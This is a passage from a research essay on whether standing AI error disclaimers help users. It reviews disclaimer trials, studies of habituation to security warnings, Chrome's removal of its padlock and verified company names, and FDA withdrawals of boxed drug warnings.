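With no intervention, people followed right advice only slightly more often than wrong advice. Highlighting and implied answers made people follow wrong advice significantly less often. They also seemed to make people follow right advice less often, though that drop could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer made people follow right advice more often and wrong advice less often. It raised the ratio of the two rates, right to wrong, from 1.17 to 1.62, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.04).

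This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak. Neither of the disclaimer's two effects was clearly significant on its own. The improved ratio was one of 36 comparisons that Bo and colleagues reported across the two tasks, and one or two of those would be expected to reach p = 0.04 by chance. The groups also did not differ significantly in how many LSAT questions they finally got right.

The disclaimer did not help people rely on the model more appropriately in the jar problems. People who saw it moved less far toward the model's estimate, whether or not the estimate was good. The value of this general caution depends on how often the model is wrong.

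On the LSAT, the implied-answer group followed wrong advice 19 percentage points less often than people who saw the advice alone, and right advice 8 points less often. Suppose these differences are real and apply to 100 disagreements between a user and a model. If half the advice is wrong, people avoid nine or ten pieces of bad advice and miss four pieces of good advice. If only a tenth is wrong, they avoid about two bad pieces and miss about seven good ones. A warning that makes people more cautious about all advice can therefore do more harm than good once a model is accurate enough, unless following bad advice is much more harmful than missing good advice.

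Bo and colleagues asked participants not to consult outside sources, even though the disclaimer told them to verify the advice. Any benefit must therefore have come from people thinking harder about the question.

### Students with marks at stake

An earlier classroom trial came closer to ordinary use. In March and April 2024, Bo, Kumar and colleagues, in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, gave students in a university database course in Canada a tutor built on GPT-4 while they worked on an assignment for bonus marks. The assignment was completed by 199 students. For roughly half the class, chosen at random, the researchers instructed the tutor to end each reply with a reminder to be careful about its accuracy.

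The students first answered a difficult question alone and then revised their answers with the tutor's help. The tutor was bad at the question, which the researchers had not intended. On average, revising lowered students' marks by 0.10 out of 1, while their confidence in their answers rose.

Students lost 0.05 of a mark with the disclaimers and 0.14 without them. If that difference is real, a sentence at the end of each reply prevented more than half the loss. But the p-value was 0.06, and the number of changes students made to their answers did not differ significantly between the groups. The disclaimer group also wrote significantly longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words instead of 22. Bo and colleagues think the warnings may have led students to explain themselves more fully. The students could also have been questioning the tutor's answers more, but word counts alone are not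 enough to tell.

When the researchers asked for comments, no student mentioned the disclaimers. Several wanted citations or links to the course material so that they could check the tutor's answers more easily. One wanted a guarantee that any mistakes would be "on [LLM Tutor] and not on me."

Both trials put the disclaimer inside the reply, where anyone who read to the end would see it. A standing notice below the text box is easier to overlook, so these results probably show the effect of a fixed warning under favorable conditions.

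Evidence from health questions is weaker still. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people how they would respond to 15 invented chatbot answers about symptoms, seven of which had disclaimers. The share who said they would seek a second opinion ranged from about 50 to 89 percent for answers with a disclaimer and from about 41 to 88 percent for answers without one. The ranges overlap almost completely, but this is weak evidence about the effect of disclaimers because the answers also differed in accuracy, tone and medical problem. For example, one answer with a disclaimer said that heartburn is never dangerous. Most participants recognized that this was wrong, so they had good reason to want a second opinion whether or not they noticed the disclaimer. Denecke and Gabarron call their study exploratory, and everyone saw the answers in the same order.

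### Nobody counted the checks

Blanchard and colleagues compared general warnings with other ways to make people scrutinize AI answers and concluded that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. Source citations did better, apparently because they make an answer easier to check. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail also looked promising, and in one study they helped people detect errors in three kinds of task. Explanations could backfire by making people rely more on the AI's answers, whether right or wrong.

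However, the conclusion about general warnings rests on very little research. Only three of the 18 studies in the review's main table tested a general warning or disclaimer: the trials by Kiyak, by Spearing, and by Bo, Wan and Anderson. The reviewers classify all three as studies of reliance only, so none shows whether people who saw the warning checked the AI's answers more.

Researchers can directly measure whether readers check what they read. *Trusting ChatGPT at JBEE* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2024), written by one of the experimenters, describes an experiment in which people read paragraphs by humans or by ChatGPT and could pay for a fact-check. People who saw a label identifying the author as human or ChatGPT were more likely to buy the check than people who saw no label. Yet they did not trust human authors significantly more than ChatGPT, so asking only about trust in the two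 kinds of author would have missed the change in behavior. The label did not warn of errors, so the experiment does not show that an error notice would have the same effect, but researchers could use the same method to test one.

For an assistant, the equivalent would be to record how often people open a cited source or search for the same fact elsewhere, and how often those checks find the error. Better sources might help if a notice leads people to check more but they still miss the errors, though people may not open those sources if the notice doesn't lead them to check at all.

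### No trial has taken the notice away

All of these trials were short. The typical participant in the LSAT and jar experiment finished in under ten minutes, the trickle-down experiments took about the same time, and the conversations about quarrels ended after eight messages from the user. Someone who uses an assistant every day for a year might see its notice thousands of times. Bo, Wan and Anderson expect that people may learn to ignore a fixed disclaimer, so even their positive result may not last.

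The stakes were also mostly low. The medical cases were fictional, and the best performers on the LSAT and jar problems could earn a bonus of 26 cents, but the database students could lose marks. People might check more carefully when a wrong answer could cost them money or damage their health, but they might also be in more of a hurry. None of these trials shows which is more likely.

The biggest gap is that every trial added a warning, whereas a company considering removal needs to know what happens when a familiar one goes away. Medical students in the group without the notice had probably already seen it on ChatGPT's website if they had used ChatGPT before, and hiding it for one experiment would not have erased what they knew. The trial could have found no difference because the students had never learned anything from the notice, or because they had learned it long ago.

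If regular users learned from the notice long ago that the assistant can be wrong, they might behave the same after it is removed, while new users would never get that warning. Some regular users might also notice the change and conclude that the company now vouches for the answers. That effect could occur only in a trial that removes the notice from people used to seeing it.

A company could run such a trial by hiding the notice from randomly chosen accounts for several months and changing nothing else on the screen. The trial would need to include both new and regular users, and to record whether they check answers as well as whether they rely on them too much. Outside researchers would struggle to do this because they do not control the interface. Microsoft's original plan for Copilot would have made a poor experiment, because the more cautious organizations would probably have switched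 the notice back on, making it hard to separate the effect of the notice from the effect of working in a cautious organization.

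## What repetition does to warnings: experiments with computer security alerts

The trials of AI notices were too short to show what repetition does, so the best evidence comes from computer security alerts, such as browser warnings about dangerous websites and the lists of permissions that phone apps request.

### Why people stop responding

According to the theory behind most research on habituation, the brain forms a mental model of a warning when a person first sees it and automatically compares later warnings with that model. If they match, the person relies on the model and pays less attention to the warning. Attention partly returns after a break, because the model fades, and when a warning looks different enough not to match the model.

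Fatigue reduces a person's response to everything, whereas a habituated person responds less to the familiar warning but still reacts normally to something new. Researchers can therefore tell the two apart by mixing new images in with the repeated ones.

A person may also read a warning, understand it and ignore it for a good reason. Suppose an office worker gets a security alert every morning because her company has set up its internal website badly. She knows the alert is a false alarm, so making it red would not change her mind, though it might help a colleague who has stopped noticing it.

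### Brain scans and eye movements

Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance, Brock Kirwan and their colleagues studied habituation with functional MRI, which estimates brain activity from changes in blood flow. Their 2015 paper, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, reported that activity in the brain's visual processing centers dropped sharply at the second exposure to a warning and fell further with later exposures.

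In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (2020), Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues showed 22 people 20 security warnings and 20 ordinary software screenshots, six times each. They showed another 20 screenshots only once, to check that people were not just getting tired. Activity in many brain regions kept falling across all six showings. Some regions responded more strongly to warnings than to ordinary screenshots, but their responses to both declined at a similar rate. An earlier study by Anderson, Vance and colleagues found that habituation was more severe for warnings. The two studies differ on whether people habituate faster to warnings than to other images, but neither suggests that alarming content protects warnings from habituation.

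These experiments took place in single sessions, so they could not show whether attention recovers overnight. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned 15 people on five consecutive days and tracked their eyes. Each day, participants saw 20 warnings four times in the same form and another 20 in four different forms: with a symbol, on a red background, with a jiggle, and with a zoom. The researchers call the changing warnings polymorphic.

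On the first day, people's eyes stopped at an average of 9.1 points on an image. By the fifth day the average had fallen by about a fifth, to 7.35, with more than half of the fall coming between the first and second days.

A night without warnings restored some of the lost attention. Each repetition within a day reduced the number of stops by about 0.25, or roughly 0.75 over the four showings. At the first showing the next day, people made 0.37 more stops than at the last showing the day before, recovering about half the loss. In the eye-tracking data, this recovery appeared to shrink as the week went on, but the brain scans did not clearly show the same decline.

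Changing a warning's appearance slowed habituation but did not prevent it. Compared with unchanging warnings, the number of stops fell about a third less steeply within a day and about a fifth less steeply across days, but overnight recovery was no greater.

The setting was highly artificial. Participants lay in a scanner and rated 160 warnings a day, with nothing at risk. People who look less at a warning are also not necessarily less safe, since they may recognize a familiar warning at a glance and still do the right thing.

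### Three weeks of risky apps

To find out whether people's behavior changed too, Vance and colleagues ran a field experiment with students using their own Android phones. The researchers built an app store and told the students it had no connection with the research team. Every weekday for three weeks, each student had to download and rank three apps. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested.

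The forbidden permissions were charging purchases to the user's credit card, deleting photos, recording audio at any time, and selling web-browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on these before they started, and were told in the instructions that they could lose their course credit for reviewing too many dangerous apps. They saw an average of 4.7 permission warnings a day, about a third of which listed a forbidden permission. The researchers counted a warning as heeded if the student rejected the app.

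The experiment began with 134 students, and the analysis included the 102 who completed at least seven days. One group of 55 always saw the same design, while the other 47 students saw a design that changed each time, drawn from 16 versions.

| Design of the warning | Risky apps rejected at the start | Risky apps rejected after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 87% | 55% |
| Changing | 87% | 76% |

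Students may also have become less careful because they reasonably concluded that the warnings were false alarms, since nothing bad happened to those who installed a risky app. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but point out that it applied equally to both groups. It could explain the fall in both groups, but not why the group with the unchanging design ended up 21 percentage points lower, so that difference is the best evidence for habituation.

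The students became careless even though they remembered the rule and still cared about it. In a survey at the end, they rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6.0 out of 7, compared with 2.0 for the harmless ones. People can therefore stay worried about a danger in general and still miss it when it appears.

These figures suggest that a worn-out warning can still be useful. After three weeks, students who saw the same design every time still rejected more than half of the risky apps. The store assigned permissions at random, so without the permission list they couldn't have known which apps to reject. An AI notice is less useful to someone who does look at it, because it doesn't identify the wrong answers.

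### How ordinary notifications wear out new warnings

People can become habituated to a warning they have never seen if it looks like something they see all the time, which psychologists call generalization. Vance, Eargle and colleagues tested this in *The Fog of Warnings* (2019) with 600 people recruited online, who sorted pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, a small box showed their score, and they had to click to dismiss it. For half the participants, a security message appeared instead of the score after the first picture, before they had seen any score boxes. The other half got the message after seeing 14 score boxes.

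Two of the messages looked much like the score box. One asked for access to the user's location. The published odds imply that about 25 percent of people allowed this when the message came first, and about 46 percent when it came after 14 score boxes. The other asked to install a browser extension, and the share who allowed it rose from about 25 to 39 percent, which was only just significant. Responses to two messages that looked different, about saving a program and opening a spreadsheet with macros, did not change significantly.

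To check for general fatigue, the researchers showed some people a picture of a yellow duck instead. These people took about as long to respond to the duck after 14 score boxes as at the start, so general fatigue probably was not the cause.

The evidence that visual similarity caused the difference is less conclusive. The messages also differed in meaning, and only about 3 percent of people saved the program in either position, so the experiment could have missed a large change. People also responded faster to that message after the score boxes (p = 0.021), although the paper describes the change as not significant. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2025), a later journal article by the same group with the same main title, supports the main finding. In its two field experiments and one brain-imaging experiment, habituation spread from notifications to warnings. Making warnings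 look different, or requiring a different action to respond to them, reduced the effect.

If habituation generalizes to AI notices, new users may already be habituated to them. A line of small print at the bottom of a screen looks like the copyright lines and legal text that people have ignored for years, so someone opening an assistant for the first time could overlook its notice.

### Browser warnings that people heeded

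Repetition does not make every warning fail. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analyzed more than 25 million warnings shown to Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox users during ordinary browsing. It measured the click-through rate, the share of warnings that people dismissed to continue to the site.

| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (harmful software) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
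| Phishing (sites that steal passwords) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL (the browser cannot verify the site's identity) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

All six warnings filled the page and required a decision. Most people turned back at five of them but clicked through the sixth, Chrome's SSL warning. Its click-through rate was more than twice that of Firefox's SSL warning.

Design probably accounts for part of that gap. Firefox's warning included a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted," though the number of clicks needed to continue seemed to matter little. Firefox could also remember a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Someone who visited the same misconfigured site nine times would add nine click-throughs to Chrome's total and one to Firefox's. Chrome also blocked access to some important sites when their certificates failed, so the warnings people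 could dismiss were more often for lower-stakes sites. Akhawe and Felt estimated that this blocking could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points.

The most common type of SSL error in Chrome had the highest click-through rate, 81.8 percent, and people dismissed it fastest. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as a sign of warning fatigue, their term for paying less attention to warnings that appear often. We would also expect this behavior from people who have learned that the error is usually harmless. Malware and phishing warnings were almost always correct, while SSL warnings often appeared because the site's owner had made a mistake. In earlier research that Akhawe and Felt cite, 20 percent of the thousand most popular SSL sites triggered a false warning. Akhawe and Felt could not separate warning fatigue from this reasonable distrust because they did not follow individual users over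 time.

Very few people looked for more information. They clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6 percent of Chrome's SSL warnings, and nobody in the Firefox sample opened the technical details. Most users will probably also ignore the link to an AI policy that Microsoft lets administrators add to Copilot's notice, even if the policy contains something they need to know.

### From pop-ups to a line below the text box

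Unlike nearly all of these warnings, a standing notice never interrupts anyone. Users do not have to dismiss it, so researchers have no clicks to count, and users are never forced to choose between safety and convenience. The security experiments suggest that people will soon stop looking at the notice, but they do not measure how soon, or how this affects whether people check the assistant's answers.

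An older experiment described by Akhawe and Felt is a closer comparison. Egelman and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to 60 people who thought they were taking part in a study of shopping. Among those who followed the links, 90 percent of people who saw Internet Explorer's passive warning, which did not block the page, fell for the fake sites. So did 45 percent of those who saw Internet Explorer's interrupting warning, and none of those who saw Firefox's. The groups were small and the browsers are outdated, but the differences are large. Even the passive warning appeared only on suspicious sites, whereas an AI notice appears with every answer. Chrome's padlock, discussed in the next section, was also a passive signal.

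People may also have a sensible reason to become less attentive to an AI notice. If an assistant is right nine times out of ten, someone who checks every answer will usually find nothing wrong, and will find errors even less often as models improve. People who check less might then have learned accurately how reliable the assistant is.

But people can learn the wrong lesson if they do not see the harm. *Digital Security Under Compound Threats* (2026) examines this problem in a much more dangerous setting, among North Korean defectors facing surveillance in China. It distinguishes adaptive habituation, in which people relax because they have learned more about the threat, from erosive habituation, in which they relax only because nothing bad has visibly happened. An AI user can relax in either way. A programmer who runs the assistant's code soon finds out whether it works, but someone who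 repeats a false historical date at dinner may never hear that it was wrong. The second person's growing trust is not good evidence that the notice has become unnecessary.

### Studies of repeated AI warnings

Research on AI notices has only begun to address repetition. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) argues that users may come to treat disclaimers as background text because the same words appear regardless of topic or risk. It also suggests that a disclaimer may increase trust if people take it as a sign that the system is honest about its limits. Both ideas are plausible, but the paper bases its argument about repetition on earlier warning research, not on measurements of people using an assistant for months.

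In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) followed 45 frequent chatbot users for two weeks. They built a browser extension in which a second language model checked each reply for problems such as overconfidence or a possible hallucination. A small label below the reply showed whether the model had found any, and clicking the label opened an explanation. Nearly all participants said they had become more aware of possible harms, and one reported realizing that chatbots "may be inaccurate more often than I had previously thought." This awareness did not necessarily lead to visible changes in behavior.

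The labels varied from one reply to the next, so people should have habituated to them less than to a fixed notice. But greater awareness did not reliably change what people did. The two-week study was also shorter than the app experiment, and much shorter than the time many people spend using an assistant.

A statistical paper offers a way to measure the effect of repetition directly. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) concerns people who make decisions with the help of an algorithm, and it divides the algorithm's effect at a given time into two parts:

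τ = δ + Δ

For a notice, τ is its effect on people who have been seeing it for some time, δ is the effect it would have on the same people if they were seeing it for the first time, and Δ is the change due to repetition. Suppose 8 percent of answers are checked by people without a notice, 12 percent by people seeing it for the first time, and 9 percent by comparable people who have seen it for six months. Then δ is 4 percentage points, τ is 1 point and Δ is −3 points, so repetition has removed three quarters of the effect.

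The paper also points out that repetition can change when people follow an algorithm, as well as how often. Regular users of an assistant might similarly check fewer answers but get better at choosing which ones to check. If a trial counted only checks, this improvement would look like a loss, so researchers also need to record how many of the wrong answers people catch.

### Remove the notice or redesign it?

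People cite habituation as a reason either to remove a notice or to redesign it. Those who favor removal say that a notice nobody sees is clutter, an argument trade groups have also made against a New York bill requiring such notices. Removing it might even help other warnings, since habituation generalizes and each routine message can weaken the important ones. Those who favor redesign blame the notice's design and say a better one would work. *Research* (Bolkan, 2018), an article about the app and brain-imaging experiments, quotes Vance recommending both fewer warnings and more visual novelty.

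The evidence for novelty is encouraging but limited. In the app experiment, changing designs preserved much of the students' caution for three weeks, but they saw fewer than five warnings a day. An assistant's user may see the notice dozens of times a day for years, and a line that keeps jiggling could become irritating long before that. Microsoft's option of bold type changes the appearance only once, so people would probably get used to it too. A test in the first week could greatly overestimate how well bold type would work a year later.

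Assistants could also show the notice less often. Attention partly recovered overnight, so a notice that appeared only at the start of a conversation, or when someone returned after a break, might get more attention than a permanent one. But people might then have no reminder when they ask a risky question an hour later.

To choose between removal and redesign, a company could add a group with a redesigned notice to the removal trial described in the previous section. If people with the redesigned notice caught more wrong answers than people without a notice, and people with the current notice did not, the company should change the design. If people looked at the redesigned notice but still caught no more errors, the problem would lie in the notice's content or in how hard the answers are to check, and a more novel design would not help. The company would also have to count the correct answers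 that people rejected and measure the time they spent checking.

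## Why Chrome removed its padlock icon

Browsers have marked encrypted websites with a padlock since the 1990s. In 2023 Google removed the padlock from Chrome's address bar, after years of research on how people understood it and similar signals. In 2019 Google had removed another permanent signal, the verified name of the company behind a website, after an experiment on millions of users.

### What the padlock meant and what people saw in it

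HTTPS, the encrypted version of HTTP, stops anyone between the user and the site, such as a stranger on the same café wifi, from reading or altering the data they exchange. The padlock meant only that a page used HTTPS. Criminals can use HTTPS on a fake bank website as easily as a bank can on its real one, and by 2023 nearly all phishing sites had the padlock too, as Google acknowledged in *An Update on the Lock Icon* (Chromium Blog, 2023).

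Many people thought the padlock meant more than a secure connection. For *It builds trust with the customers*, Von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark surveyed 1,880 American Chrome users for Google and asked them to pick the padlock's meanings from a list. About 74 percent chose "the website is secure," and 51 percent chose a statement that it was safe to enter data there. Only 11 percent expected a secure connection and nothing else, and Google later published that figure as the share who understood the icon.

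The 11 percent figure depends on strict marking, which excludes another 59 percent who expected a secure connection but also chose at least one other meaning. Someone who knows what encryption does might reasonably tick "the website is secure" as well. The 30 percent who did not expect a secure connection had clearly misunderstood. Carroll's *Do you know what the padlock icon on your web browser means?* reports a survey in which only 5 percent of UK adults understood the padlock.

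Google had already tried to fix the problem by redesigning Chrome's security indicators. In *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators* (Harris, Walker and colleagues, 2016), thousands of people rated forty candidate icons and seven short phrases, and Chrome adopted the three indicators the team selected. The survey with the 11 percent figure came five years after that redesign.

### Hiding company names from millions of people

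Until 2019, Chrome also displayed a company's legal name and country next to the address of some websites, such as PayPal's. To have its name shown, a company had to buy an Extended Validation (EV) certificate and pass an identity check that took days or weeks. The name was supposed to help people spot fakes, because a criminal copying PayPal's website should not be able to get a certificate in PayPal's name.

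Showing a company's legal name beside the padlock had obvious weaknesses. The budgeting site mint.com appeared as "Intuit Inc.," a name many of its customers may not have recognized. One researcher registered a company called "Stripe, Inc." in a different state from the payments company and got a certificate for it.

Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, tested whether the name affected what people did. For two weeks in January 2019, Google hid the name but not the padlock from a random 1 percent of users of the standard version of Chrome, and compared them with another 1 percent who saw both. Each group included millions of people using the web as usual.

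The researchers measured actions a worried person might avoid, such as submitting a form or letting Chrome fill in a saved credit card. They also recorded how long people stayed on a page, how they left it, and how often they opened the site information panel behind the padlock.

| On sites with a verified name | Name shown | Name hidden | 95% interval for the difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
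| Forms submitted, relative to page visits | 43.45% | 43.49% | −0.30 to +0.37 |
| Saved card details used when offered | 55.52% | 55.91% | −1.21 to +1.99 |
| Downloads started, relative to page visits | 3.77% | 3.44% | −1.05 to +0.38 |
| Visits ended by closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% | −0.15 to +0.03 |
| Information panel opened, relative to page visits | 0.25% | 0.02% | −0.24 to −0.22 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. People opened the panel far less often without the name, but they did nearly as much in it. Thompson and colleagues think many of the extra openings may have come from curiosity or accidental clicks on a large target.

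The team also ran three online surveys. In one, 1,242 people in the United States and Britain saw a login page for PayPal or the bank HSBC. The country code beside the company's name was correct, missing, or wrong (Mexico, Russia or Brazil). People felt about equally comfortable logging in whichever version they saw, and at most 8 percent of any group mentioned an odd country code. The second survey compared two designs from Apple's Safari browser, one with the company name and one without, and again found no significant difference.

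The third survey showed 1,180 people a Google login page with an address that belonged to tinyurl.com. Six of the seven designs were meant to draw attention to the real address. Overall, 85 percent of participants said the website was Google, and none of the designs made people significantly less comfortable logging in.

### Why unchanged behavior was the decisive evidence

A company name can protect people from a fake website only if they hold back when it is missing. Hiding the name on the real PayPal site safely showed people what they would have seen on a perfect copy. If they had been relying on the name, some would have hesitated to enter a password or card number. They carried on as before, so they would presumably have done the same on the copy.

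This is stronger evidence than a survey showing that few people understand the name. Someone can feel uneasy when a signal disappears even if they couldn't explain it, or never look at a signal they can explain perfectly. The experiment also removed a signal that people were used to, which none of the trials of AI notices did.

The Chrome experiment was also large enough to rule out a relative change of more than about 1 percent in how often people submitted forms, whereas Kiyak and colleagues' small trial could not rule out a large effect. The Chrome result for downloads was less conclusive, because the interval still includes a fall of more than a quarter. Thompson and colleagues do not report deciding in advance how large a change would matter, but the interval for forms is so narrow that almost any sensible threshold would have led to the same conclusion.

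The overall averages could still hide an effect on particular sites. When the researchers examined the 20 most-visited sites with verified names, they found that users of one site averaged 14.3 page visits without the name and 18.6 with it. The difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, although the researchers could not adjust for how much each person browsed overall. An AI company should expect the same difficulty, since removing a notice might change nothing across millions of everyday questions and still make people less careful about drug doses.

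The experiment also tested only one kind of attack, a convincing copy with nothing else visibly wrong. On a site with a strange address, a missing name might have prompted someone to look more closely. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, conceded in its explanation of the change that no single study proved the name completely ineffective. It also based the decision on earlier laboratory research, the space the name took up, and the confusion that some legal names caused.

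The PKI Consortium, an industry group for companies that sell certificates, objected in *Why Are You Removing Website Identity, Google and Mozilla?* (2019) that people cannot protect their privacy without knowing who is asking for their passwords and card numbers. People do need to know this, but the experiment suggests that most of them were not learning it from the name in the address bar.

### People did respond to the padlock

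The evidence on the padlock was different. In their survey, von Zezschwitz and colleagues also showed people an unfamiliar online shop in a simulated Chrome browser. With the padlock, 74 percent said they would probably continue with their order. That fell to 53 percent when a neutral settings icon replaced the padlock and to 50 percent when there was no icon. Among people who saw no icon and mentioned that the padlock was missing, only 17 percent said they would probably continue.

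Google removed the padlock because people trusted it for something it did not show, not because everyone ignored it. Among people who mentioned the padlock when judging the shop, 88 percent of those who misunderstood it thought the shop seemed trustworthy, compared with 75 percent of those who understood it. On a phishing site, that extra trust would help the criminal.

Survey answers probably exaggerate the effect, because people who have just been asked to judge a shop's security look harder for clues than people who are just shopping. Google also tested a neutral icon in place of the padlock during real browsing, in a trial it announced in 2021. According to the Chromium Blog, people opened the site controls more often and expressed no confusion. The post gives no figures on purchases or passwords, so there is less public evidence for removing the padlock than for removing company names.

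### From marking safe sites to marking unsafe ones

Google could remove the padlock only after encryption had become normal. In 2013, only 14 percent of the top million websites supported HTTPS. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the encrypted share of page loads in Chrome rose from about 30–45 percent in 2015 to 95–99 percent around 2020.

Google started warning users about unencrypted pages well before it had finished removing the signs that a page was secure. In February 2018, when at least 68 percent of Chrome traffic on Windows and Android was encrypted, Schechter announced in *A secure web is here to stay* (2018) that Chrome would soon label every unencrypted page "Not secure". Three months later, Schechter explained in *Evolving Chrome's security indicators* (2018) that the changes followed the principle that people should expect the web to be "safe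 by default" and get a warning when something is wrong.

| Date | What changed in Chrome |
|---|---|
| July 2018 | "Not secure" appears on all unencrypted pages |
| September 2018 | The word "Secure" disappears from encrypted pages, leaving the padlock |
| October 2018 | "Not secure" turns red when someone enters data on an unencrypted page |
| September 2019 | The verified company name moves into the panel behind the padlock |
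| September 2023 | A neutral settings icon replaces the padlock |
| October 2026 | Chrome asks all users for permission before opening an unencrypted public site |

Other browsers also dropped the company name. Computerworld's *Chrome, Firefox to expunge Extended Validation cert signals* reported that Safari had done so in 2018 and that Firefox would follow in October 2019. In 2023, Chrome moved the padlock inside the panel on computers and Android phones, next to a description of the connection. On iPhones, where tapping the padlock had never done anything, Google removed it entirely.

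The slides for Thompson and colleagues' 2019 paper illustrate the idea with two car dashboard lights, "check engine" and "engine OK". Nobody would notice the "engine OK" light going out, but a driver whose dashboard is normally dark will probably notice the "check engine" light coming on.

Chrome has taken the last step in the table. On 21 October 2026, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) announced in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that the permission request was on by default for everyone, after an earlier launch for people who had chosen extra protection. They wrote that the "Not secure" label was not enough because people can overlook it, it never appears when an unencrypted page instantly forwards them to another site, and it appears only after the browser has made the risky connection.

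Google also worked to keep the new warning rare, which should slow habituation. Chrome does not ask again about a site that someone visits regularly, and it does not warn about private addresses, such as a home router's settings page. In a trial before the launch, the typical user got less than one warning a week. *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes Google's early figures from the launch, in which nearly 95 percent of desktop users see no warning in a given week and fewer than 1 percent see three or more. In 2015, when more than half of page loads were unencrypted, such a forceful warning would have appeared too often to tolerate.

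A company that followed this pattern would start marking its assistant's doubtful answers while the standing notice was still in place. It would remove the notice only once wrong answers were rare and the marks had been shown to work.

### What a browser knows and an assistant does not

A browser can detect whether a connection is encrypted because it sets up the encryption itself. When Chrome opens a page without a warning, the connection is encrypted, except in known cases such as private addresses and sites the user has already approved. An assistant has no such test for whether its answer is right. It can only estimate this, and its estimates may be inaccurate.

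Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and a checking system marks 80 percent of the wrong answers and 5 percent of the right ones. It would mark 40 wrong answers and about 48 right ones, so more than half of its warnings would be false alarms. The other ten wrong answers would be unmarked, and without a standing notice, nothing on the screen would distinguish them from the roughly 900 unmarked right answers. Some users might take the missing mark as a sign that the company had checked the answer.

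An accurate signal can still mislead people if it measures something narrower than what they care about. The padlock correctly showed that a connection was encrypted, but people took it to mean that the website was trustworthy. People could similarly misread Gemini's green highlighting, since the web content that matches a highlighted statement may be wrong. A company that replaces its notice with confidence signals would therefore have to test both how accurate the signals are and what people think they mean.

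The padlock and company name were also reassurances, whereas the AI notice is a warning. Thompson and colleagues considered their experiment low-risk because hiding a reassurance would, at most, make people more cautious on legitimate websites. If hiding an AI notice has any effect, it will probably make people less cautious, including when the answer is wrong. Wrongly removing the notice is therefore riskier, so a company should want stronger evidence before removing it for everyone.

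Chrome's closest equivalent to a warning about mistakes is the "Not secure" label, although it appears only where there is a problem. When people overlooked the label, Google kept it and added a warning that people have to answer before the page loads.

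## Drug and food warnings that were withdrawn

Google could change Chrome's address bar on its own, but a company that sells a prescription drug in the United States needs the agreement of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to remove the most prominent warning on its label. The FDA announces these decisions and usually gives its reasons, so drug labels are a good record of what evidence has been enough to remove a warning. Congress made the decision for the artificial sweetener saccharin, which carried a cancer warning for more than two decades.

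### How a boxed warning goes on and comes off

A prescription drug's label, also called the package insert, is a long document written for doctors. A boxed warning is a part of the label set inside a thick black border, usually at the start. The FDA began requiring these boxes on some drugs in 1979, according to MDedge's *Boxed warnings*. According to RAPS's *Pharmaceutical Labeling in the US*, a handbook for drug regulation professionals, the FDA may require a box for serious warnings, especially about risks that may lead to death or serious injury. It may also require one for a serious side effect that doctors or patients can prevent or make milder.

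The FDA can add a boxed warning without proof that the drug causes the harm. Most boxes follow reports, received after a drug goes on sale, that suggest what MDedge calls a "possible and plausible association." Petitions from public interest groups or signs of serious toxicity in animals can also lead to a box. Drug Topics' *A Boxed Warning Goes Away* notes that the FDA adds boxes far more often than it removes them. This is probably partly because worrying reports can justify a box that only a very large trial can later show to be unnecessary.

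Either the manufacturer or the FDA can propose removing a boxed warning. Pfizer asked the FDA to remove the box from its drug varenicline, while the FDA asked the makers of menopausal hormones to change their labels. The FDA can consult its advisory committees of outside experts, who discuss the evidence in public and vote, but the FDA makes the final decision. After the box is removed, the risk usually stays on the label in a less prominent section called Warnings and Precautions. Removing a box is therefore similar to Chrome moving the verified company name into a panel instead of deleting it.

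### Varenicline and the trial that the FDA ordered

Varenicline, which Pfizer sold as Chantix, helps people stop smoking. After it went on sale, the FDA received reports of serious changes in patients' mood and behavior. In 2009 the agency required a boxed warning on Chantix and on Zyban, GlaxoSmithKline's brand of the stop-smoking drug bupropion. It also ordered the two companies to run a large trial.

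The reports could not show that the drugs were to blame, because people who give up smoking can become depressed, agitated or suicidal even without medication. When someone starts varenicline, stops smoking and feels desperate two weeks later, neither the patient nor the doctor can tell whether the drug or quitting was responsible. To find out, researchers have to compare people who quit with the drug to people who quit without it.

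Pfizer tried to have the boxed warning on Chantix removed before the required trial was finished. In 2014 it submitted analyses that pooled earlier randomized trials, along with observational studies, which follow people who chose their own treatment. Pharmacy Times' *FDA Panel Recommends Removing Boxed Warning from Chantix Label* reports that two FDA advisory committees voted to wait for the trial. Waiting meant the box might keep putting smokers off a drug that worked, but the advisers wanted the better evidence.

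That trial, EAGLES, enrolled 8,144 smokers at 140 centers in 16 countries. The researchers randomly assigned them to varenicline, bupropion, nicotine patches or a placebo for 12 weeks, then followed them for another 12. Neither the participants nor the staff knew who was getting which treatment. Half of the participants had a stable psychiatric diagnosis, most often a mood disorder such as depression. In its summary, the FDA (2016) reported the share of each group that had a clinically significant psychiatric side effect.

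| | Varenicline | Bupropion | Nicotine patch | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No psychiatric diagnosis | 3.1% | 3.5% | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| Psychiatric diagnosis | 12.2% | 11.8% | 9.8% | 9.5% |

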